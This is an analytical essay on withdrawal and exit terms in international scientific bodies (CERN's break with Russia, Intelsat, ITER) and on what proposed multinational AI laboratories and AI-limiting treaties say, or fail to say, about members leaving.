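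Before the war, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Several hundred of them belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, north of Moscow, which has its own agreement with CERN.

### From the invasion to the expiry

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 8 March the CERN Council condemned the invasion, suspended Russia's observer status, ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutes and promised to support Ukrainian physicists (CERN, 2022). On 25 March it condemned the Russian institutes that had publicly backed the war. It also stopped giving newcomers from Russian institutes contracts of association, which visiting researchers need to work at CERN while employed elsewhere.

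The agreement itself stayed in force. In June 2022 the Council declared that it intended to end the agreement at its expiry date, but would keep watching events in Ukraine. CERN's director-general, Fabiola Gianotti, described this as "leaving the door ajar" (Research Professional News, *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*).

The war went on, and in December 2023 the Council made its decision final. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) gives the end dates as 30 November 2024 for Russia and 27 June 2024 for Belarus, which had aided the invasion. The Council ended the memoranda under which the two countries' institutes took part in individual experiments on the same dates.

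### Why this was not an expulsion

CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia ran for five years and then renewed automatically for another five unless either side gave written notice at least six months before the renewal date, according to CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022). Without that notice, the agreement would have stayed in force until late 2029.

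CERN did not have to show that Russia had failed to meet its obligations, as it would have in an expulsion, because either side could stop the renewal by giving notice. This made CERN's position much easier, since Russia could claim to have done its part. The Geneva Observer's *Russian Mission to the UN in Geneva comments on G|O's CERN exclusive* quotes Russia's mission as insisting that the country was still "systematically making payments". If Russia had been a member with its payments up to date, the Council would have had to argue, in order to expel it, that invading Ukraine breached a treaty about a physics laboratory.

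Russia had better legal grounds to complain about CERN's actions before the agreement expired than about the expiry itself. From March 2022, when the agreement had more than two and a half years to run, CERN turned away newcomers and suspended exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia. It was partly complying with international sanctions, but under the Vienna Convention's rules, a party may suspend a treaty only on limited grounds, such as the other side's consent or a serious breach.

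The Council does not publish its votes. The June 2022 resolution needed two-thirds of all member states, or 16 of the 23 at the time. The Geneva Observer reported that six countries abstained on the final break with Russia: Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) repeats that report. If the same threshold applied and every other member voted in favor, the decision passed with one vote more than it needed.

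### The exception for Dubna

JINR's agreement was due to renew on 27 January 2025, so CERN had to give notice by late July 2024 to end it. The Council took up the question that June. According to Meduza, 13 of the 23 members voted to end the agreement, three fewer than the two-thirds majority required. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* reports that many countries abstained and only Hungary clearly opposed the break.

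Because the threshold counted all members, each abstention had the same effect as a vote against. The agreement renewed for five years even though 13 members, a majority, had voted to end it. If renewal had required a new majority vote, those 13 could have blocked it.

CERN's spokesperson, Arnaud Marsollier, justified the exception by saying that JINR is an international organization like CERN. It has 18 member states and sets its own science policy, according to CERN's *JINR (Observer status suspended)*. During the Cold War it was the only way for many East European scientists to take part in CERN's research. But nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia, according to public records cited by Physics Today.

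The exception is also narrow. JINR staff can stay in experiments they had already joined (Mnich, 2024, *Report from CERN*), but CERN will not start new projects or hold joint events with the institute. These staff may extend their contracts until January 2030, but CERN gives no contracts to newcomers from JINR, so the group can only shrink as people retire or leave.

Some physicists hoped that colleagues from other Russian institutes could join JINR and keep working at CERN. CERN's ban on newcomers prevented this. Meduza reports that Mikhail Kovalchuk, the head of the Kurchatov Institute, a large Russian research center, also forbade his staff to take JINR posts for this purpose and called the scientists' return to Russia "basically a gift".

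### Contracts, visas and changing employer

Anyone still employed by a Russian institute other than JINR lost their CERN contract on 30 November 2024, even if it had longer to run. In mid-2024 Swissinfo put the number affected at more than 400. Under the rules in CERN's *Changes in institute affiliation*, they also had to give up their Swiss or French residence cards at once, even if the cards had not expired. If they requested it well in advance, CERN could ask the Swiss authorities to give them two more months to settle their affairs.

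Staying longer was difficult. In Switzerland a scientist could find a new job and apply for a work permit, apply to stay without working, or claim asylum. A CERN card is not a settlement permit, which people need to apply for Swiss citizenship, but years spent in Switzerland on the card count toward the ten required.

The break applied to scientists' employers rather than their nationalities, so a Russian physicist who moved to an institute in another country could keep working at CERN. About 90 did so, finding posts in Europe or the United States. According to Joachim Mnich, CERN's research director, a few dozen scientists could not go back to Russia or had personal reasons not to. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and would have been in danger there. CERN gave priority to helping them and people whose work was essential to the accelerator or experiments.

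### Detector parts, money and computing

Russian equipment stayed at CERN. One part of CMS, a large LHC detector, contains brass from more than a million Soviet navy shell casings, which Russia delivered in 2002 and 2003. In *A Science4Peace initiative*, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024) object that the decision cut Russian and Belarusian scientists off from equipment and data that they jointly own. The Council's published summary of the decision mentions neither the return of equipment nor compensation. Even if the ownership claim is correct, Russian and Belarusian institutes can make little use of a share in a detector if their staff cannot work on it.

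CERN and its partners lost Russia's future contributions. Mnich put these at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running and maintaining the experiments, plus equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades to the accelerator and detectors. The annual sum is less than 0.2 percent of what CERN's members owe for 2026. Losing the equipment was a bigger problem because the upgrades of CMS and ATLAS, another large detector, were already late for technical reasons. According to Mnich's slides from July 2024, some critical parts had no spare time left in their schedules.

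It is unclear whether Russia paid everything it owed before cooperation ended. The Russian mission claims that Russia paid regularly, but CERN suspended exchanges of funds in 2022, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Mnich expected no Russian contributions "from 2025 onwards", which suggests that some were still arriving in 2024. The Council's summary does not mention billing Russia for the equipment Russia had promised. By contrast, a state that leaves ESA still owes its share of contracts already signed.

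A group of Russian computing centers called RuTier-2 was part of the worldwide grid that stores and processes LHC data, and it served all four large LHC experiments. CERN ended its relations with Russian institutions on 30 November 2024, so the grid presumably lost the centers' capacity.

The experiments also had to replace people who knew how particular parts worked. ATLAS spent the months before the agreement expired moving tasks and knowledge to its other institutes. Mnich thought CERN had managed this in most cases, but that there might be "exceptions where science will suffer".

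### Data and authorship

Russian physicists need CERN's recorded data, not just its published results, to make new discoveries, and the experimental collaborations control most of that data. After Spain left CERN, Spanish physicists could still work from shared film, but an LHC collaboration can end a former colleague's access by closing a computer account.

About 100 doctoral students had to leave, but CERN let them keep access to the data for a year to finish their theses. Mnich hoped to extend this for those who needed longer. Anyone can also use the Open Data Portal, where the LHC experiments release some of their data with the software to analyze it. Ali and colleagues note that physicists have already published papers using the portal, but consider it only a partial and temporary substitute.

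Problems over authorship began long before the agreement expired. According to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023), the big CERN experiments put their publications on hold after the invasion. In February 2023 they agreed to replace the names of Russian and Belarusian institutes with a generic phrase describing the author as working at an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN. Belle II, an experiment in Japan, dropped the affiliations of all its authors.

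Scientists who went back to Russian institutes stay on the author lists for one year, as does anyone else who leaves. Physicists can take much longer than that to analyze their data, so someone who spent years building a detector may get no credit for a discovery made with it.

### The argument within CERN

Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian member of ATLAS, told Physics Today that the question was whether to keep working with Russian institutes and JINR "while they support the war". She also accused them of working on military projects and on technology with both civilian and military uses. By her count, at least 78 of JINR's Russian partner institutes were under sanctions for supplying the Russian military or trying to. Vladimir Putin visited JINR on 13 June 2024, a week before the Council took up its agreement with the institute.

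Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the Council, warned that JINR gave Russian spies a "backdoor" to the latest science. CERN answered that it was a peaceful and transparent organization. Since CERN publishes its results, a spy would gain little from the physics itself, though the engineering might be more useful. Hryn'ova's objection is harder to answer because a partner that helps the Russian military can be unacceptable even if it learns nothing useful from CERN.

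Scientists at CERN and the German laboratory DESY founded the Science4Peace Forum in March 2022, and its members are the main critics of the break. They argued that sanctions put no pressure on the Russian government and harmed scientists who were not responsible for the war, many of whom had signed petitions against it. Sasha Glazov, a DESY physicist from Dubna, feared that young Russians would turn to China or to work that helps the military. Kovalchuk's delight at getting his scientists back gives this argument some support.

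Ali and colleagues also ask whether governments will still put money and people into CERN if it can later exclude them. This is a serious concern for partners that pay for equipment years before they get results. So far there is little sign of this reluctance. Brazil became an associate member three months after the Council's decision, and Mnich listed applications from Chile and Ireland that July. But countries prepare such steps over several years, so the effect on trust may take longer to appear.

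CERN had a partial precedent. In the early 1990s it excluded Serbia and Montenegro, but it did so to carry out a mandatory UN Security Council decision, according to *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025). Russia can veto any such decision against itself, so CERN's members had to decide for themselves.

That judgment left CERN open to a charge of inconsistency. Rindler-Daller (2025), in *On CERN and Russia*, asked why CERN had not stopped working with the United States during the wars in Vietnam and Iraq. In its 2022 resolutions, the Council cited the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and CERN's own values, but gave no general test for when a war should end cooperation. A government considering an agreement with CERN cannot tell from the resolutions what would lead CERN to end it.

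Some supporters of the break want it to be temporary. Gerson Sher, a former U.S. official who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, backed a boycott of JINR if it was helping the war effort. He expected relations to resume once the war ended.

### The position in 2026

CERN had not restored its ties with Russia by mid-2026. The published decisions in CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (June 2026) include nothing on Russia or JINR. JINR's participation continues under the restrictions of March 2022. Its agreement now runs to 27 January 2030, according to CERN's *FAQ for those affiliated to JINR*. It will presumably renew again unless one side gives notice by July 2029.

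Russia would need a new agreement to return. If the Council again required two-thirds of all members, 17 of the current 25 would have to vote in favor. Nine countries could then block the agreement by abstaining, much as abstentions prevented the Council from ending cooperation with JINR.

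## Exit terms at Intelsat and ITER

A state that leaves CERN or ESA does not get its contributions back. Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, did repay departing members. It could do so because it earned revenue from selling satellite links for telephone calls and television. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, sells nothing. Its treaty barred members from leaving for ten years, and a member that leaves now must still pay its share of building the machine.

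### Intelsat's shares followed use

Eleven countries set up Intelsat under interim agreements in 1964. By the mid-1990s it had more than 135 members and 24 satellites. Its permanent treaty dates from August 1971 and took effect in February 1973, according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981).

Each member state either signed a second document, the Operating Agreement, or named a telecommunications company to sign it. The signatory provided the capital and received the returns.

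A signatory's investment share equaled its share of the signatories' total use of the satellites. If the signatories together paid $100 million in charges over six months and one of them paid $4 million, its share was 4 percent. Intelsat recalculated the shares every March. Signatories whose shares had grown paid in, and those whose shares had shrunk got money back. Every signatory held at least 0.05 percent, even if it did not use the satellites.

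A member that lost interest could therefore recover most of its money without leaving, by sending less traffic through Intelsat's satellites. It could also decline an increase in its share if other signatories were willing to take it instead.

### Three months' notice

Under Article XVI of the Intelsat treaty, any member state could leave on three months' notice, with no initial waiting period. JAXA, Japan's space agency, reproduces the treaty in its collection of space law.

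A state withdrawing from Intelsat and its signatory lost their votes as soon as the withdrawal notice arrived. Unlike an ESA member, the state could not vote on its own exit terms during the notice period. In return, it took on no new obligations from that day. It owed only its share of liabilities from earlier acts and its share of the capital for contracts that Intelsat had already authorized, much as a state leaving ESA pays committed sums. Intelsat's Board of Governors could waive some or all of what the state owed.

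If the telecommunications company left without the state, the state had to take its place, name another company or leave as well. A country could therefore remain a member even if its company left for commercial reasons.

Intelsat was stricter than CERN about late payment. A signatory that was three months late with a capital contribution automatically lost its rights. After another three months, the other signatories could declare that it had withdrawn. The member states could do the same to a state that broke the treaty. In either case, the signatory was entitled to a settlement.

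The treaty also protected members from being forced to leave because their status in the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, had changed. Britain had no such protection at Galileo, where it lost access to the secure signal by leaving the EU.

### What Intelsat paid a departing member

Article 21 of the Operating Agreement gave the Board three months after a signatory's exit to propose a settlement. The Board started with the original cost of Intelsat's assets and subtracted depreciation and debts. It then corrected for any past underpayment or overpayment of the members' return on capital, and multiplied the result by the signatory's share. With simple numbers and no correction, the calculation looks like this:

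| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Original cost of satellites and other assets | $500 million |
| Less depreciation | $150 million |
| Less loans and unpaid bills | $50 million |
| Value of Intelsat | $300 million |
| Payment for a 4 percent share | $12 million |

If Intelsat had also authorized contracts before the notice that needed another $100 million of capital, the departing signatory would have to contribute $4 million. The Operating Agreement treated this as capital too, so Intelsat would eventually repay it, whereas a state leaving ESA never gets such payments back. If the signatory also owed $1 million in overdue charges, it would pay $5 million and receive $16 million, a net $11 million before interest.

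A former signatory might have to wait for its money, because Intelsat could spread the payment over the same period in which it repaid the remaining members' capital. Intelsat used its revenue first for running costs and reserves, then to repay members' capital, then to pay former members, and only then to pay the remaining members a return on their capital.

The price was based on accounting value, so a departing signatory received nothing for the profits it might have earned by staying. But if the satellites were about to become obsolete, their accounting value would be too high, and a signatory that left early would be overpaid at the others' expense. Similarly, the first states to leave a failing CERN could avoid paying toward its final deficit.

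The signatory also kept any acquired rights that the settlement had not already paid for, probably including existing rights to use inventions from Intelsat's research. ESA's convention leaves unclear whether a former member can go to arbitration, but Intelsat's Operating Agreement required arbitration for disputes with former signatories, though both sides had to agree before using Intelsat's own procedure.

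### Who left Intelsat, and why a threat to leave was weak

These terms made joining fairly safe, since a government could get most of its capital back if it changed its mind. Telecommunications companies in non-member countries could also apply for satellite capacity, and Intelsat had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service. A state that left gave up its vote and the return on its capital, but it could remain a customer.

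A threat to leave therefore gave a member little bargaining power. The others would have to buy out its share, but they would probably keep its business. A large user that could move its traffic to another satellite system had more leverage, because its departure would also reduce Intelsat's revenue.

At least one member used the clause. The Republic of China (Taiwan) gave notice on 10 September 1976 and left on 10 December. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977. The timing suggests that the issue was which government represented China, but the United Nations record gives no reason for the withdrawal and mentions no settlement. It lists no other withdrawals up to 1981.

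A state that wanted to rejoin Intelsat would have bought its new share at the valuation then in force, as any new signatory did. CERN, by contrast, can ask a returning state for a special contribution toward machines that state has already helped to fund.

Intelsat's repayment rules are now history. In 2001 its members transferred most of its assets to a private company.

### ITER's lock-in and its host

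ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community. They signed its treaty in November 2006. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) reproduces the text.

Under Article 26 of the ITER agreement, no member could give notice of withdrawal until the treaty had been in force for ten years. It took effect in October 2007, so members have been able to give notice since October 2017. The notice period is the same as ESA's.

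Euratom can never withdraw from ITER, because it is the "Host Party". France, where the reactor is located, is not a separate party to the treaty, so it has no membership of its own to give up. ESA lets a host state leave if the state compensates the agency for lost property, and ESA can then build a ground station somewhere else. ITER has only one reactor, which cannot be moved, so the project would probably end if the host left.

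As host, France must also dismantle the reactor. ITER must build up a fund for this while the reactor operates. When the experiments end, ITER has up to five years to shut the facilities down safely and hand them over to France, along with the fund.

### What a member leaving ITER still owes

Withdrawal from ITER does not affect a member's contribution to the construction cost. According to ITER, Europe pays 45.6 percent of that cost and the other six members pay 9.1 percent each. Members deliver about 90 percent of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings, so a former member might have to keep making reactor parts for years.

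Suppose construction costs €20 billion and a member's share is 9.1 percent, or €1.82 billion. If the member has delivered €1.2 billion when it leaves, it still owes €620 million. If the total cost then rises to €24 billion, its share becomes €2.184 billion and it owes €984 million.

The treaty does not specify which of these debts the member owes. The other members could argue that withdrawal leaves a member's contribution unchanged, so the former member must pay its percentage of the final cost. The former member could reply that the Council sets the total budget unanimously, and that nobody can bind a former member to an increase it had no vote on. The first argument fits the wording better, but a tribunal might hesitate to impose an unlimited debt.

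Large cost increases are a realistic prospect at ITER. In October 2025, the EU's auditors put Europe's expected bill at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion (about 19 percent) more than before, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026). ITER has no rule like ESA's, which lets a state leave an optional program after a 20 percent overrun.

A member that withdraws while the reactor is operating must also pay its agreed share of the cost of dismantling it. This obligation does not apply yet, because ITER is still under construction. Europe finished its last section of the reactor's vacuum vessel only in the autumn of 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). A member that doubts the project therefore has a financial reason to leave before operation begins, since it would avoid the cost of running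 and dismantling the reactor. However, it would have helped to pay for a machine it could not use.

The remaining members might struggle to collect these debts. The treaty provides for consultation and mediation, but a dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. A former member that stopped delivering components would breach the treaty, but the others could not take it to a tribunal without its consent.

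### Licenses that survive withdrawal

ITER's annex on information and intellectual property defines a former member's rights more clearly than ESA's convention does. It distinguishes generated intellectual property, which members or the ITER Organization create through the project, from background intellectual property, which they developed earlier or elsewhere.

- **Publicly funded fusion research:** Members and the ITER Organization must license what they generate to all members, free of charge. Nobody can revoke these licenses.
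- **Commercial fusion:** Members can also obtain licenses for commercial use, on terms at least as good as those offered to outsiders. The owner can revoke such a license only if the holder breaks its contract.
- **Background technology:** If a member builds its existing technology into a component, the other members generally get a free license for public research when the project needs that technology.
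- **Trade secrets:** The ITER Organization may use a member's trade secrets to build, run and repair the reactor. The other members get only a promise that the owner will try to license the secrets or sell them the parts.

Article 9 of the annex provides that these rights and obligations, "in particular all granted licenses", continue after a member withdraws. The former member and the remaining members can keep using what they licensed to each other, so a country that made a vital component could not disable the reactor by withdrawing its patents.

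It is less clear whether a former member is entitled to licenses for inventions made after it leaves. The other members have the better argument for refusing, because the annex requires licenses for "Members" and Article 26 preserves only rights created before withdrawal. The former member could argue that the annex gave it a right to receive licenses, and that this right survives along with the licenses it already holds. The annex also defines improvements to existing technology, but has no rule on whether an old license covers them.

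A former member would still have some access to new results, because ITER must publish its scientific findings or make them widely available after a reasonable delay. But it would lose its place in the experiments and probably its right to new patented technology. ITER plans twenty years of experiments, so most of what members hope to learn is still to come. This gives them a strong reason to stay, especially since a member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction costs.

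A former member also remains bound to use ITER technology only for peaceful purposes, at least the technology it received before leaving. The article on peaceful use does not mention former members, so this duty depends on the general rule in Article 26 that existing obligations continue.

### Nobody has left ITER, and Russia is still in it

None of ITER's seven members has withdrawn. E2's *Switzerland is back playing a full role in European fusion energy research* (2026), from a Swiss research magazine, still listed them all in September 2026. Their staying is weak evidence that the exit clause works, because they have been free to leave for only nine years and would have saved little by leaving.

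Helfer argues that negotiators must balance the safety of an easy exit against the commitment that a hard one creates. Intelsat made exit easy and attracted more than a hundred members, while ITER made it hard and has seven. Their membership also differs because every country needs telephone links but few have large fusion programs.

ITER's strict rules also protect a member that the others might want to remove. The treaty has no expulsion clause, as a White House spokesperson pointed out after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (quoted by Ambrose for the American Physical Society). In 2025 the EU's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed to members of the European Parliament that Russia could not be excluded, according to Leave Russia's *international thermonuclear experimental reactor*.

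The EU is therefore in a harder position at ITER than CERN's members were when their cooperation agreement with Russia came up for renewal. It cannot expel Russia, and as host it cannot leave. Ending the treaty early requires all members to agree, including Russia. Under the Vienna Convention, the other six could act together if Russia seriously breached the treaty, but arguing that the war in Ukraine is such a breach would be as hard as it would have been at CERN.

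ITER has continued to cooperate with Russia. Andersen (2026) reports in *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* that ITER signed a research and training agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026, and that Russia's science minister visited the site in July. Russia also supplies specialized technology, so removing Russia would disrupt construction even if the treaty allowed it.

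Switzerland lost its place in ITER from 2021 to 2025, when its membership of Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution, lapsed. Article 26 did not protect Switzerland because it takes part through that body and is not a separate party to the ITER treaty. It rejoined Fusion for Energy on 1 January 2026 under a new agreement with the EU. According to E2, membership lets Swiss companies bid for the body's contracts and gives Switzerland a seat on its governing board.

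A threat to block an extension of the ITER treaty may soon give members more bargaining power than a threat to leave. The treaty expires in 2042, and its last five years are reserved for shutting the reactor down. That leaves too little time before 2037 for twenty years of experiments. The Council can extend the treaty by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by 2036, so any member could refuse to agree unless the others met its demands.

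## What proposals for joint AI laboratories say about leaving

The founders of Intelsat and ITER wrote exit terms into their treaties. Four recent proposals for joint AI development cover membership, funding and computing in some detail, but none sets terms for a member that decides to leave.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with talent, data and chips but not enough of them to build leading models alone. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a co-author. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a European institution that would cost €30 to €35 billion over its first three years.

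The research group Forethought models its proposed international AI project on Intelsat. Its note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The author calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

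The AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations, launched Project Tapestry in 2026 so that institutions in different countries could train a shared model. The AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* page lists India's publicly funded BharatGen, Monash University in Australia and Stony Brook University in the United States among the participants.

| | Bridge-power partnership | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Project Tapestry |
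|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Mid-sized economies, not named | EU and nearby states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada; a lower tier for others | The United States and eight allies as founders; other states and large companies can buy in | Universities, companies and nonprofits |
| Model weights | Founders choose between licensing, central hosting and open release | Open at first; licensed or hosted as models become more dangerous | Encrypted and split among the founders | Open shared model; partners own their adapted versions |
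| Compute | A few core sites plus members' data centers | A central site and hubs in several countries | Half in the United States, half in other founding states | Each partner keeps its own |
| Benefits | Licenses and access, perhaps in proportion to contributions | Model access by membership tier; research spread among members | Profits in proportion to investment | Improved shared model and the right to adapt it |
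| Rule on leaving | None | Expulsion only | None | A "right to exit", without terms |

### Cut off by a partner instead of a supplier

Supporters of a joint laboratory mostly fear dependence on a foreign supplier. Abecassis and colleagues put the United States' share of the world's AI compute at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. They warn that a country using American or Chinese models could face "service degradation or even a full cut-off". In their view, a government should not base its defense plans or vital services on a system it could lose the legal right to use.

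Proposals for joint AI laboratories offer members "guaranteed AI access" but do not explain what happens to the guarantee when a member leaves. They cite CERN, ITER and Intelsat as precedents but do not discuss those organizations' exit clauses. If the partnership hosted its models centrally, the other members could cut off access for a departing state's hospitals and ministries on the day it left. By the standard the proposals set, a government should not rely on such a system until it knows the exit terms.

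Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of states with different interests will find it harder than a single state would to keep up a blanket refusal to share. This is plausible for outsiders in general but less reassuring for a single departing member, since the EU's 27 remaining governments also had different interests and still kept Britain out of Galileo's Public Regulated Service.

Petropoulos and colleagues think that existing institutions often lack clear rules for disciplining members. They propose penalties ranging from suspended voting rights through restricted access to sensitive technology to expulsion. A member could therefore lose access to the best models while remaining in the institution and, presumably, still paying. One ground for expulsion is "deliberate obstruction" of the institution's mission, a dangerously vague term. Britain lawfully blocked ELDO's budget in the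 1960s, and its partners might well have called that obstruction.

The proposal mentions voluntary departure only in its chapter on funding, which says that CERN's members commit for at least seven years and can then, in theory, withdraw. This is out of date because CERN's seven-year waiting period ended in 1961.

Their preferred legal form, a Joint Undertaking, creates another risk. The EU sets up these public-private bodies under its own law. Britain, Switzerland and Canada would be full members with votes, but the EU could presumably amend the founding law without their agreement. Unless that law protected their status, a rule change could end their access even if they had not resigned or broken any rule.

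Tapestry's designers have thought more about the danger of losing access than those behind the other proposals. At a planning meeting in May, Christopher Nguyễn of the software company Aitomatic described a principle he called "anti-capture". "You can't participate and then have things yanked from you," he said, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*. The AI Alliance's launch announcement, *Project Tapestry* (2026), promises protections "enforceable at the protocol level, not dependent on policy or goodwill". In other words, the location of the data and computers should protect partners, whatever the contract provides.

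### What a leaver would probably keep

Without exit terms, a government would have to work out its position from the rest of each plan.

What a member could keep after leaving the bridge-power partnership would depend almost entirely on how the founders distributed the models. A former member could go on using an openly released model but could immediately lose access to a hosted one. The proposal assumes licensing as an illustration, so the license would have to specify whether it survived withdrawal, as ITER's licenses do. Leading AI companies, according to the proposal, protect their methods mainly as trade secrets rather than patents. A departing state's researchers would leave knowing some of those secrets, and a license could do little to prevent that.

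In the CERN for AI proposed by Petropoulos and colleagues, a member that left would keep less as the models became more powerful. The institution would at first publish its models' weights, later license the weights of riskier models to approved companies, and run the most dangerous models itself. Even at the licensing stage, a departing government might hold no weights of its own, and its companies might lose their approval. The proposal does not provide for a former full member to move to the lower membership tier, which gives access to cloud products and less sensitive research, although that would be a natural place for it.

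Forethought's draft is the most detailed of the proposals, but it leaves unclear what would happen to a departing state's shares. Members buy equity in the project, with 52 percent for the United States and 15 percent for the other eight founders together. Intelsat had a formula for buying out a departing member, but the draft has none. It does let companies and individuals hold shares without votes, so a former member could reasonably ask to keep its shares on the same terms.

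A country that left would also lose its right to buy advanced AI chips, which the draft lists as a benefit of membership. It could still buy access to some models, trade in AI products and receive a small share of the profits, but only as a non-member "in good standing". That status requires a country not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's permission. A country that left to build its own leading model would therefore lose access to all AI-related trade.

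Deciding whether a country is in good standing takes two-thirds of the votes, which are allocated by equity share. With 52 percent, the United States could block any such decision alone. The draft does not specify whether a former member would need a vote to gain good standing or would keep it until a vote removed it. The United States could deny a former member good standing under the first rule and preserve it under the second. Forethought's summary of the plan also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders, which would let any four of the nine block a decision, but the treaty text omits this condition.

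Forethought's draft includes two measures to stop the United States, the largest member, from seizing the project once it has built AGI. Leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centers, and the weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them. But the draft has no rule requiring a founder that leaves lawfully to give up its access to the switches or its part of the weights.

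Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists membership, voting shares, benefit-sharing and enforcement among the details still to be worked out, but not exit. The omission is surprising in a plan modeled on Intelsat.

Of these proposals, the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* would let a departing partner keep the most: its data, its computers and any model it had adapted. The project's technical website includes "the right to exit" among the things countries need. A trial that finished in September 2026 gives some idea of how leaving might work. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models by exchanging weights, while each site's training data stayed where it was. When one site dropped off the network, another could continue training from the last update it had received.

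A partner that left would lose the exchange of updates, which seems to matter a good deal. In the same trial, halving how often the sites merged their weights made the result about a third worse for the same total amount of training. A former partner could still download later versions of the shared model if the consortium kept releasing them openly. In *Consortium Training*, Wampler (2026) expects outside users to adapt these models too.

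It is less clear what the other partners would keep if one left. The designers have discussed a way to remove an individual partner's contribution from the shared model, but they have not published a rule on whether a departing partner could demand this. The project's legal and governance arrangements are still being developed.

Tapestry can offer generous terms to those who leave because its shared model is meant to be open. A laboratory that considered its weights too dangerous to publish could not offer the same terms. Tapestry is still small, and plans to make its first attempt at a leading model in summer 2027 at the earliest, if it can find the compute, data and money.

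### Withdrawal clauses in treaties to limit AI

Draft treaties to restrict AI do have withdrawal clauses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to ban the development of superhuman AI, published a model agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state would have to give 12 months' notice to withdraw. During that time, the treaty's governing bodies could act to ensure that the state did not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate.

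This clause goes further than the exit clauses at CERN, ESA, Intelsat or ITER, which may leave a former member with debts but do not dismantle its own capabilities. It makes sense for a ban, because a state that left with its chips intact could do what the treaty prohibits. In a joint laboratory, it would deter states that want to join to become more capable. It might also be hard to apply to the largest powers. The agreement's Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either might be able to veto measures against itself.

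*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty that caps training compute. Finke considers the case where a country outside the treaty starts building a data center large enough to catch up with the members. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a member that had to give longer notice might still be bound by the cap when its rival was ready to train.

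The partners in a joint laboratory would need time to replace what the leaver supplied, which is a reason for a longer notice period. If a departing host took a large data center with it, the others would need at least four months to build another, and the fastest planned build at the largest scale takes 12 months. CERN's and ESA's notice periods of 12 to 24 months would allow enough time for that, but they would also keep a dissatisfied member paying for what could be several generations of models.

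As of June 2026, China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is not a joint laboratory, had no rules on leaving. It had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no charter, according to Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*.

### Whether to settle exit terms at the founding

The main reason to put off exit terms is to get a project started sooner. The United States passed its satellite communications law in August 1962, and Intelsat's founders signed their first agreements two years later. They were able to sign that quickly partly because they called the agreements interim and left the hardest disputes for later. The permanent treaty took effect in 1973, eight years after Intelsat's first satellite reached orbit.

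Several designers of AI projects want a similar approach. Forethought's draft treaty is also interim, to be replaced within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The AI Alliance does not want "to spend years designing the perfect institution" before starting technical work. Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries that wait may be unable to afford entry. If negotiators spent a year arguing over how to divide a future model, the partnership might never build it.

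Delay does not suit every member equally, though. In 1964 the Europeans expected American dominance in satellites to fade, so they could hope for better terms later. The permanent treaty gave them better terms, capping the American share of the vote at 40 percent, down from 60.1 percent at the start. Forethought points out that American dominance in AI could instead grow over time. A smaller member that postponed the issue would then be bargaining over exit after it had come to depend on the project. Britain was in a similar position when it negotiated over Galileo after announcing that it would leave the EU.

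Exit terms that let a departing member keep a copy of the model weights might also encourage members to leave. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion in 2028, so a member with a 10 percent share would pay $660 million. That member could then leave with the finished model and avoid paying for the next one, and other members might follow.

This is a good reason to avoid generous exit terms, but a weak reason to have none. Even if the treaty had no exit clause, a member that already held a copy of the weights could still leave. Its partners would then have to rely on the Vienna Convention's default rules, which do not settle what a former member may do with information it received lawfully. A written clause could require the departing member to return the copy or pay for it. Clear exit terms may also help recruit members. Finke expects governments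 to change their minds about AI's risks and benefits faster than they do in other fields, and so to prefer agreements that leave them a plausible way out. He adds that states without one are more likely to break the rules.

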